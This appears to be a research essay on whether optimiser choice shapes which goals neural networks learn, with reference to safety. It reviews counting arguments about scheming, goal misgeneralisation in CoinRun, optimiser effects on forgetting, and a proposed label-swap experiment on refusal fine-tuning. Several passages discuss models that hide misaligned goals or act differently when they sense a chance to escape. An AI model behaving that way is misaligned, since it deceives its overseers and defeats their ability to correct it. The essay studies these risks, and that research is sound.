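Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would lead us to expect networks to memorise their training data and fail on everything else. They take the example of a network trained on 992 additions of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training examples is

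19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to almost all other additions, yet the network generalises. Networks can represent the bad functions too. Goldstein and colleagues, whom Belrose and Pope cite, rewarded a network for errors on held-out data. They found weights with nearly perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. These weights were close to the ones SGD found in ordinary training, which scored 98.5%.

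Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "schemer" and "not a schemer", each gets 50%, however many goals each includes. They apply the same criticism to the hazy version, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

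When the coin in CoinRun moved in 2% of the training levels, the agent learned to seek it, even though countless strange rules would also have fit those levels and failed elsewhere. When the coin stayed in one place, the agent learned a goal that was also simple but wrong. The failure of the prediction that networks would overfit therefore shows that training strongly favours some solutions, but not that it favours the intended goal when another simple goal fits equally well.

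In the comments on the essay, defenders of the argument replied that one should count settings of the weights, not functions. In a network with 20 weights that can each take two values, a rule that depends on only five of them leaves the other 15 free, so 32,768 settings implement it, while a rule that depends on all 20 may have only one. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules and correctly predicts that networks generalise. It also turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument, whose result depends on how compactly a real network could implement scheming. The commenters did not settle that question. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returns to the general form of the argument.

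Belrose and Pope also argue that networks favour more direct solutions than scheming. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, and that long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to implement in shallow networks. Networks also favour functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices subtle signs that it could escape.

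Both points have weaknesses. A language model that writes out its reasoning can use the network many times, and so follow a much longer chain of reasoning than a single pass allows. Language models can also learn abrupt changes in behaviour. A small cue in the prompt was enough to bring out misalignment in the models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned, though those models were not scheming.

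Another objection, based on a view that Belrose and Pope defend, is that a goal is a convenient summary of behaviour, and a network need not contain a separate part that stores one. CoinRun gives this view some support. Langosco and colleagues found that the component of the agent that chose actions and the component that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. But the objection changes the argument's wording more than its practical force, because even if the agent had no stored goal, its behaviour in training did not reveal that it would run past a coin in the middle of the level.

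### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Another challenge is that the choice of optimiser may matter little. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether training finds the same functions as repeatedly drawing random weights until some fit the training data. If it does, the bias comes mainly from the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights, rather than from the optimiser.

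Researchers used SGD to train a small network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images but new random starting weights. They recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images, which can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways. Drawing random weights until a network fit the training data would take far too long, so they estimated the results of this random sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width.

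The two procedures agreed closely. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of each procedure's results. The 913 labellings that both procedures found covered 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random draws. Adam, RMSProp and two other optimisers gave broadly similar results, as did other architectures and datasets. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already found signs of the same agreement for Adam and another variant of SGD.

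Mingard and colleagues conclude that the optimiser is not the main reason networks generalise, though they found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser, batch size and learning rate. This fits the finding that well-tuned optimisers differ only slightly in ordinary test accuracy.

But the method treats two networks as the same if they give the same labels to 100 images of the kind they trained on. It cannot detect differences on noisy, attacked or unfamiliar images, where Ma and colleagues found large gaps between SGD and Adam. In CoinRun, a comparison on 100 levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not distinguish agents that seek the coin from agents that run right. The tasks also had only two classes, and most runs stopped as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, before any slow effect of the optimiser could build up.

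Even if the agreement did extend to unfamiliar inputs, the argument about goals would still hold, because the loss would be the same for goals that fit the training data equally well. The bias towards one of those goals would come from the architecture and the starting weights, so a developer who wanted a different goal would gain little by changing the optimiser.

### Predicting goals from the history of training

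If training worked like a random draw among the models that do well on the final task, earlier stages of training would not affect the result. Carlsmith suspects that the path training takes does matter, and experiments by Brown and Young support this for small agents. Brown and Young trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

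Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they largely did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

With scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs, this formula correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

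Brown and Young then predicted the preferences from the training history alone. Their method replaces the network with a few numbers that represent how much the agent values different features, and adjusts those numbers to increase the reward in each stage of training. It predicted preferences well, including for types of training history that they had not used to fit it. The bias of these agents is now understood well enough that someone who knows how an agent was trained can make a good guess about behaviour that its training reward does not reveal. Language models also go through several stages of training, but it is uncertain whether so few numbers could describe what they learn.

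The training method can also affect which goal an agent acquires. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares several methods in games like those of Langosco and colleagues, and varies how often the training levels separate the intended goal from a substitute. All the methods almost always scored well on levels that do not separate the goals, but their scores differed on levels that do. Agents that scored badly on those levels often scored well on the substitute goal, which had never been part of their reward, so they had kept their abilities but pursued the wrong goal.

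Neither study isolates the effect of the optimiser. Brown and Young used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm in every stage and varied the goals and their order. The agents in both studies were far too simple to understand that they were in training. The results are therefore evidence about goals that an agent acquires by accident, but provide little evidence about whether a more capable model would hide its goal on purpose.

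## Treating the optimiser as a safety choice, and the research this calls for

If developers cannot tell from a model's performance in training which goal it has, they have a reason to study the biases that lead training to one goal instead of another. The optimiser is one source of bias that they can change directly. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should stop judging optimisers mainly by speed. They want researchers to study what kind of solution each optimiser produces, and to design new ones that produce solutions with desired properties.

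Pascanu and colleagues trace the emphasis on speed in optimiser research to ideas borrowed from convex optimisation. Because large networks usually end at good solutions, many researchers came to assume that any minimum of the loss is good enough and that the optimiser only has to reach one quickly. Pascanu and colleagues argue that architecture and size determine which functions a network can represent, while the optimiser and the data help determine which of those functions training can reach. For example, recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can in principle carry out any computation. But the gradient often shrinks almost to nothing over a long sequence, so gradient descent may never find the weights for some of those computations.

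The experiments on image classifiers support the claim that optimisers affect more than training speed. It is harder to show that one can choose a property in advance and build an optimiser that produces it. Pascanu and colleagues offer two examples in support of this, which they liken to thought experiments.

### An optimiser that forgets less

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, before taking a step:

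w ← w − ηPg

In Adam, P is diagonal, so each weight has its own scaling factor. In Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, P also has entries off the diagonal, so the step for one weight can depend on the gradients of other weights.

Pascanu and colleagues expected that accounting for how weights interact would reduce forgetting. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight while the others stay fixed. Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂ and is 1 too low. Raising either weight by 1 would correct it, but an optimiser that adjusts each weight separately may raise both by 1, leaving the output 1 too high. They suspect that such wasted movement spreads what the network learns over more directions than necessary, making later training more likely to disturb it.

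They tested this on a small network that learned three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and gave all three the same starting weights in each of ten trials. After training on all three versions, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across them. Their hidden layers also had a lower effective rank, meaning they represented the images in fewer directions.

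In another test, networks were trained on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass over each pair. The network trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. These networks are tiny, though, and nobody changed the effective rank while keeping the optimiser fixed, so effective rank may not be the cause of the difference.

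In language models, the optimiser that causes the least forgetting during fine-tuning depends on how the model was pretrained. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 with either AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned both versions on mathematics, instructions and code. For each optimiser, they measured how much the pretraining loss rose for a given level of skill on the new task. The optimiser used in pretraining always gave the best trade-off. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more. Llama-2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with AdamW, also did better when fine-tuned on mathematics with AdamW than with Muon. Muon multiplies gradients by matrices, as Shampoo does, so this kind of update does not reduce forgetting in every model.

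Liu, Wang and Zhang suggest that each optimiser gives the pretrained model distinctive properties. Their AdamW models had sparser activations than their Muon models, with a few large values dominating each layer's signals. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that further updates from the same optimiser used in pretraining avoid the directions in which the pretraining loss rises fastest.

Less forgetting could help a model retain its safety training through later fine-tuning. However, Liu, Wang and Zhang measured loss on ordinary web text, so they do not show whether a model would keep refusing harmful requests.

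### An optimiser that keeps small weights small

The other example starts from Powerpropagation, a 2021 method that replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), with α > 1, and trains φ instead. Weights near zero then have small gradients and hardly move, so a few large weights come to determine most of the network's output. After training, an engineer can delete the small weights with little loss of accuracy.

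Pascanu and colleagues point out that one can get the same effect by leaving the network as it is and changing the preconditioner to

P = diag(|θ|^β), with β above 0

The case α = 2 shows why. For a positive weight, θ = φ². If g is the gradient with respect to θ, a step of gradient descent on φ changes φ by −2ηφg. This changes θ by about 2φ times as much, or −4ηθg. The step in θ is proportional to θ, so β = 1, and the learning rate can absorb the factor of 4.

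Suppose the output is θ₁ + θ₂, the target is 1, and the weights start at 0.1 and 0.01. Gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights, which end at 0.545 and 0.455. With the preconditioner, both weights grow by the same factor and end at 0.909 and 0.091. Deleting the smaller weight would change the output by 0.455 after gradient descent and by 0.091 after training with the preconditioner.

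Pascanu and colleagues rely on the original Powerpropagation experiments for evidence on real networks. Powerpropagation slows training and needs careful tuning. It also works much less well if one simply combines it with Adam, because Adam rescales the small gradients that should keep small weights in place.

Neither example is a safety test, because the experiments include no attacks, spurious features or harmful behaviour. Still, a sparse network might be easier to inspect, and a network that forgets less might be more dependable.

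### Other ways to get the same result

Pascanu and colleagues respond to the objection that developers could rewrite the model instead of changing the optimiser, as Powerpropagation does. They accept this, but reply that some properties may be easier to build into the optimiser. Developers who start from a large pretrained model also cannot easily change its architecture, but they can choose how to fine-tune it. However, the results of Liu, Wang and Zhang suggest that switching to a different optimiser for fine-tuning can increase forgetting.

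The other objection is that a system should learn useful biases from data instead of having researchers build them in by hand. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every training method already has biases, so researchers might as well understand and use them. They also doubt that more data would be enough. For example, a network trained to add numbers can do well on the range it has seen without learning a procedure that works for all numbers.

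This reply shows that some bias is unavoidable, but it doesn't show which bias would make a model safer. Dragutinović and colleagues found that whether SGD or Muon relied less on one pixel depended on how bright that pixel was. An optimiser designed to favour one kind of feature could therefore help on one dataset and do harm on another.

### Whether the data matter more

Even if optimisers affect safety, a developer with limited time might achieve more by working on the data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 language model checkpoints to find out what determines a model's loss on benchmark tasks, given its loss on general text. The pretraining data had by far the largest effect. For example, two Llama models with about 417 million weights had the same average loss of 3.58 on general text. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection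 of educational web pages, had an average benchmark loss of 4.04, compared with 4.78 for the one trained on C4, a broader collection. When the training data stayed the same, replacing Llama with Mamba, a very different architecture, changed the benchmark loss by at most 0.18.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the optimiser's settings had almost no effect, but they tested only two learning rates, two schedules and two amounts of weight decay. They also tried plain Adam but excluded those runs because they generally failed to converge, so all the remaining runs used AdamW. The results therefore provide little evidence about Muon or SGD. Models with similar average benchmark loss could also behave differently under attack or on rare inputs.

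*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) compared seven optimisers using a simplified model of a language model's output layer. The optimisers behaved differently during training. But once the learning rate and batch size were well tuned for each amount of data D, the loss fell in proportion to D^(−1/3) under all of them, and only the constant of proportionality depended on the optimiser. Halving the loss therefore took about eight times as much data with any of the seven.

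This is evidence against large differences in how efficiently optimisers learn from data, but it hardly tests the position of Pascanu and colleagues. Training a single layer with this loss is a convex problem, where they would expect the optimiser to affect mainly speed. Lee and colleagues also measured loss only on new inputs of the same kind as the training data.

The experiments on robustness and fine-tuning support the practical objection more directly. Adversarial training improved image classifiers far more than switching from Adam to SGD did. In one language model, adding 5% of well-chosen conversations to the fine-tuning data nearly eliminated emergent misalignment on general questions. Yan and colleagues call the optimiser a "security-critical component" of adversarial training, but even in their experiments, networks were robust mainly to the kinds of attack they had trained on.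 A developer should therefore usually work on the data and the training objective first. The optimiser matters most when two recipes have the same data and objective and cost about the same.

Choosing AdamW for safety reasons may slow training less than the reported speed of new optimisers suggests. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers on models of four sizes. The fastest were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If the gap stays this small in larger models, training with AdamW would need roughly 10% more computation.

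SAM's second gradient adds much more than that, but *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra computation for a combination of SAM and Muon by reusing the previous step's gradient to choose where to move the weights. Training for T steps then takes T + 1 gradient computations instead of 2T.

### What a fair comparison needs

Unequal tuning can reverse a conclusion about the side effects of training. An earlier study found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, but also forgets less. Liu, Wang and Zhang got the same result when they used only the learning rate at which each method learned most. When they included lower rates, for every LoRA model they could find a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

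Using the same learning rate, or the same rule for adjusting it, for both optimisers does not make a comparison fair either. Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rate was nearly proportional to batch size for SGD, but grew only as roughly the 0.59th power of batch size for Adam. When the batch size quadruples, the best rate becomes about 3.8 times as high for SGD and 2.3 times as high for Adam. Adam's best rate also fell as the amount of data grew, while SGD's stayed almost constant. Researchers who want to separate the optimiser's effect from those of batch size, schedule and weight decay have to vary these settings and retune the learning rate each time.

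This takes many runs, so researchers often tune small models and extrapolate. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tuned models of 124 and 210 million weights before moving to 583 and 720 million. If a difference between optimisers appears only at the larger sizes, it could be because one optimiser's settings extrapolated less well than another's.

Researchers also need to compare models with equal loss, because a model with lower loss may do better on many other tests. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that networks trained with Muon performed better under distribution shift than those trained with Adam in image and language experiments. After instruction tuning, the Muon language model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 2% to 3% lower than the Adam model's. If Muon had reached a lower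 pretraining loss, that alone might explain such a small gain.

To compare optimisers at the same loss, it is better to train models with each optimiser for several different lengths and compare finished models than to take a checkpoint from partway through the faster run. The learning rate at that checkpoint will still be high, while the slower run has finished lowering its own. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes a method that could help researchers estimate how long each optimiser needs to reach a given loss. It fits the exponents that relate loss to model size and data on a reference optimiser, usually AdamW, and then fits only a few scaling factors for each of the others.

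The tests should include several kinds of perturbation and distribution shift. Networks trained with SGD withstood noise better than those trained with Adam but relied more on some spurious features, so a single test could make either optimiser look safer.

To find the cause of a difference, researchers have to change the suspected mechanism while keeping the optimiser fixed. If sparse activations explain why AdamW models forget less when fine-tuned with AdamW, then a penalty that makes the activations less sparse during pretraining should reduce that advantage. An engineer who knew the mechanism might not need a new optimiser, since adding a penalty that makes activations sparser could be easier.

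Finally, researchers should repeat the comparisons on larger models and under reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs, so a small effect of the optimiser on early behaviour changes the data the model later trains on. This could widen the differences between optimisers, or the reward could correct them.

### A test with a misleading label

The experiment with digits and pixels could be adapted for language models. A team would fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Each request would begin with a label that names its source. In 99% of the training examples, harmful requests would have the label "forum" and harmless ones the label "textbook". The model could do well based on the content of the request, or almost as well based on the label alone. After training, the team would swap the labels and measure how often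 the model answers harmful requests.

The team would start from two versions of the same model, one pretrained with AdamW and one with Muon, and fine-tune each with both optimisers. With only one pretrained version, the effect of switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning could be mistaken for an effect of the fine-tuning optimiser.

| Possible explanation of a difference | Control |
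|---|---|
| One optimiser was better tuned | Equal numbers of trials for each optimiser, with settings chosen only by loss on ordinary validation data |
| One model had learned more | Finished runs of several lengths, compared at equal validation loss |
| Batch size, schedule or weight decay | Several values of each, with the learning rate retuned every time |
| Chance | Many random seeds, with the same order of examples for both optimisers |
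| Something peculiar to the swapped labels | Further tests with no labels, reworded requests, other languages, and l2 and l∞ perturbations of the vectors that represent the input |

Theory also suggests that SGD should rely on the label more than Muon when the label is the dominant feature, and less when it is weak. The team could write this prediction down in advance. Muon learns weak features earlier than SGD, but AdamW may too, so the gap between Muon and AdamW could be small. Adding SGD to the comparison would give a clearer test if it can reach the same loss. The team could vary the label's strength by repeating it or by changing how often it is right. If the optimisers differ, the team could remove the direction that represents the label from the model's activations and see whether the gap closes.

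Before starting, the team should decide how small a gap between optimisers would count against the idea that the optimiser matters for safety. Suppose they choose 5 percentage points, and the rate of harmful answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten runs per optimiser, the 95% margin of error on the gap is also about 5 points, so if they measured a gap of 1 point, the true gap could still be more than 5. With 50 runs per optimiser, the margin is about 2 points. The same measurement would then put the true gap between roughly −1 and 3 points, which would count against the idea for this task.

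The thesis would also fail if the gap disappeared once the team retuned the learning rate at each batch size. If the gap were large but changed direction unpredictably, the optimiser would matter, but developers could not use it to make models safer. The team should also measure the effect of correcting the labels of a few more training examples. If that reduced harmful answers by 30 points and changing the optimiser reduced them by 6, developers should correct the labels first.

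### Who funds related work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University to work on an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent. The grant is part of AISI's Alignment Project, which chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The programme has £27 million from AISI and its partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

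Energy Conserving Descent treats training as the motion of a particle that never loses energy. Gradient descent moves downhill and settles, whereas this particle keeps moving chaotically and is designed to be most likely found in low-loss regions. De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, say that the theory lets them control the distribution of results. On a range of machine-learning problems, their version matched or beat the best of several popular optimisers, including SGD, Adam and AdamW.

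Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test the optimiser on larger models and see whether they can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions" instead of simpler, misaligned ones. A known probability distribution over weights would make training more predictable, but researchers would still need a way to tell which weights belong to an aligned model. The plan also assumes that the aligned solution is the more complex one, a disputed point in the argument about scheming.

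AISI's research agenda is broader. Its *Learning Theory* lists questions about which choices of optimiser or architecture "most strongly tilt inductive bias toward helpful vs deceptive behaviour", what effects momentum and the noise from small batches have, how training behaves when a model's own actions change its data, and whether one can bound how fast a model forgets safety constraints during fine-tuning. AISI had announced another round of applications, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

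Some other funded work concerns training in general. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Ben Van Roy's project to build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Such a model could show which features of training are worth testing, even if it does not single out the optimiser.

Private funders have similar interests. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) included theoretical work on inductive biases in its 2025 guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP Research Areas*, with adversarial robustness and the likelihood of scheming among the topics. It prefers thorough experiments to theory wherever experiments can answer the question. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend about $40 million on the whole call, but inductive bias was only one of many areas. Schmidt Sciences, in *The Science of Trustworthy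 AI* (2026), asks how optimisation, data, architecture and scale shape what a model learns, and which predictions about inductive bias hold in practice.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists two open problems in basic research that are also relevant to safety: why some optimisers work better than others, and in what sense large models trained differently learn similar representations. If the representations turn out to be very similar, the optimiser may influence a model's behaviour less than small experiments suggest, although two models can use the same features differently.

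### What developers disclose

Several developers of open models name their optimisers, and some give more detail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the variant of Muon that Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2. This variant limits the model's attention scores, which can otherwise grow too large and make the loss jump. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without such a jump. These details help other engineers reproduce a stable training run, but they do not show how the choice of optimiser affected robustness or behaviour. For closed models, outsiders often have to guess which optimiser was used.

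A disclosure useful for safety assessment would state which optimiser trained each part of the model, at every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It would also need to give the batch size, learning-rate schedule, weight decay, momentum and any switch of optimiser during training, because the optimiser's name alone would not be enough. If the developer compared optimisers on smaller models, it should report the safety test results from those comparisons as well as the losses. A company that considers its training recipe a trade secret could share these details privately with an outside evaluator.

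Anyone who fine-tunes an open model can already use this information. Liu, Wang and Zhang's results suggest fine-tuning with the same optimiser as in pretraining, which is possible only if the developer has disclosed it. Evaluators would benefit mainly from comparing many models. With enough disclosures, they could check whether models trained with different optimisers tend to fail in different ways. However, differences in data and later training would make the cause hard to identify without controlled experiments.
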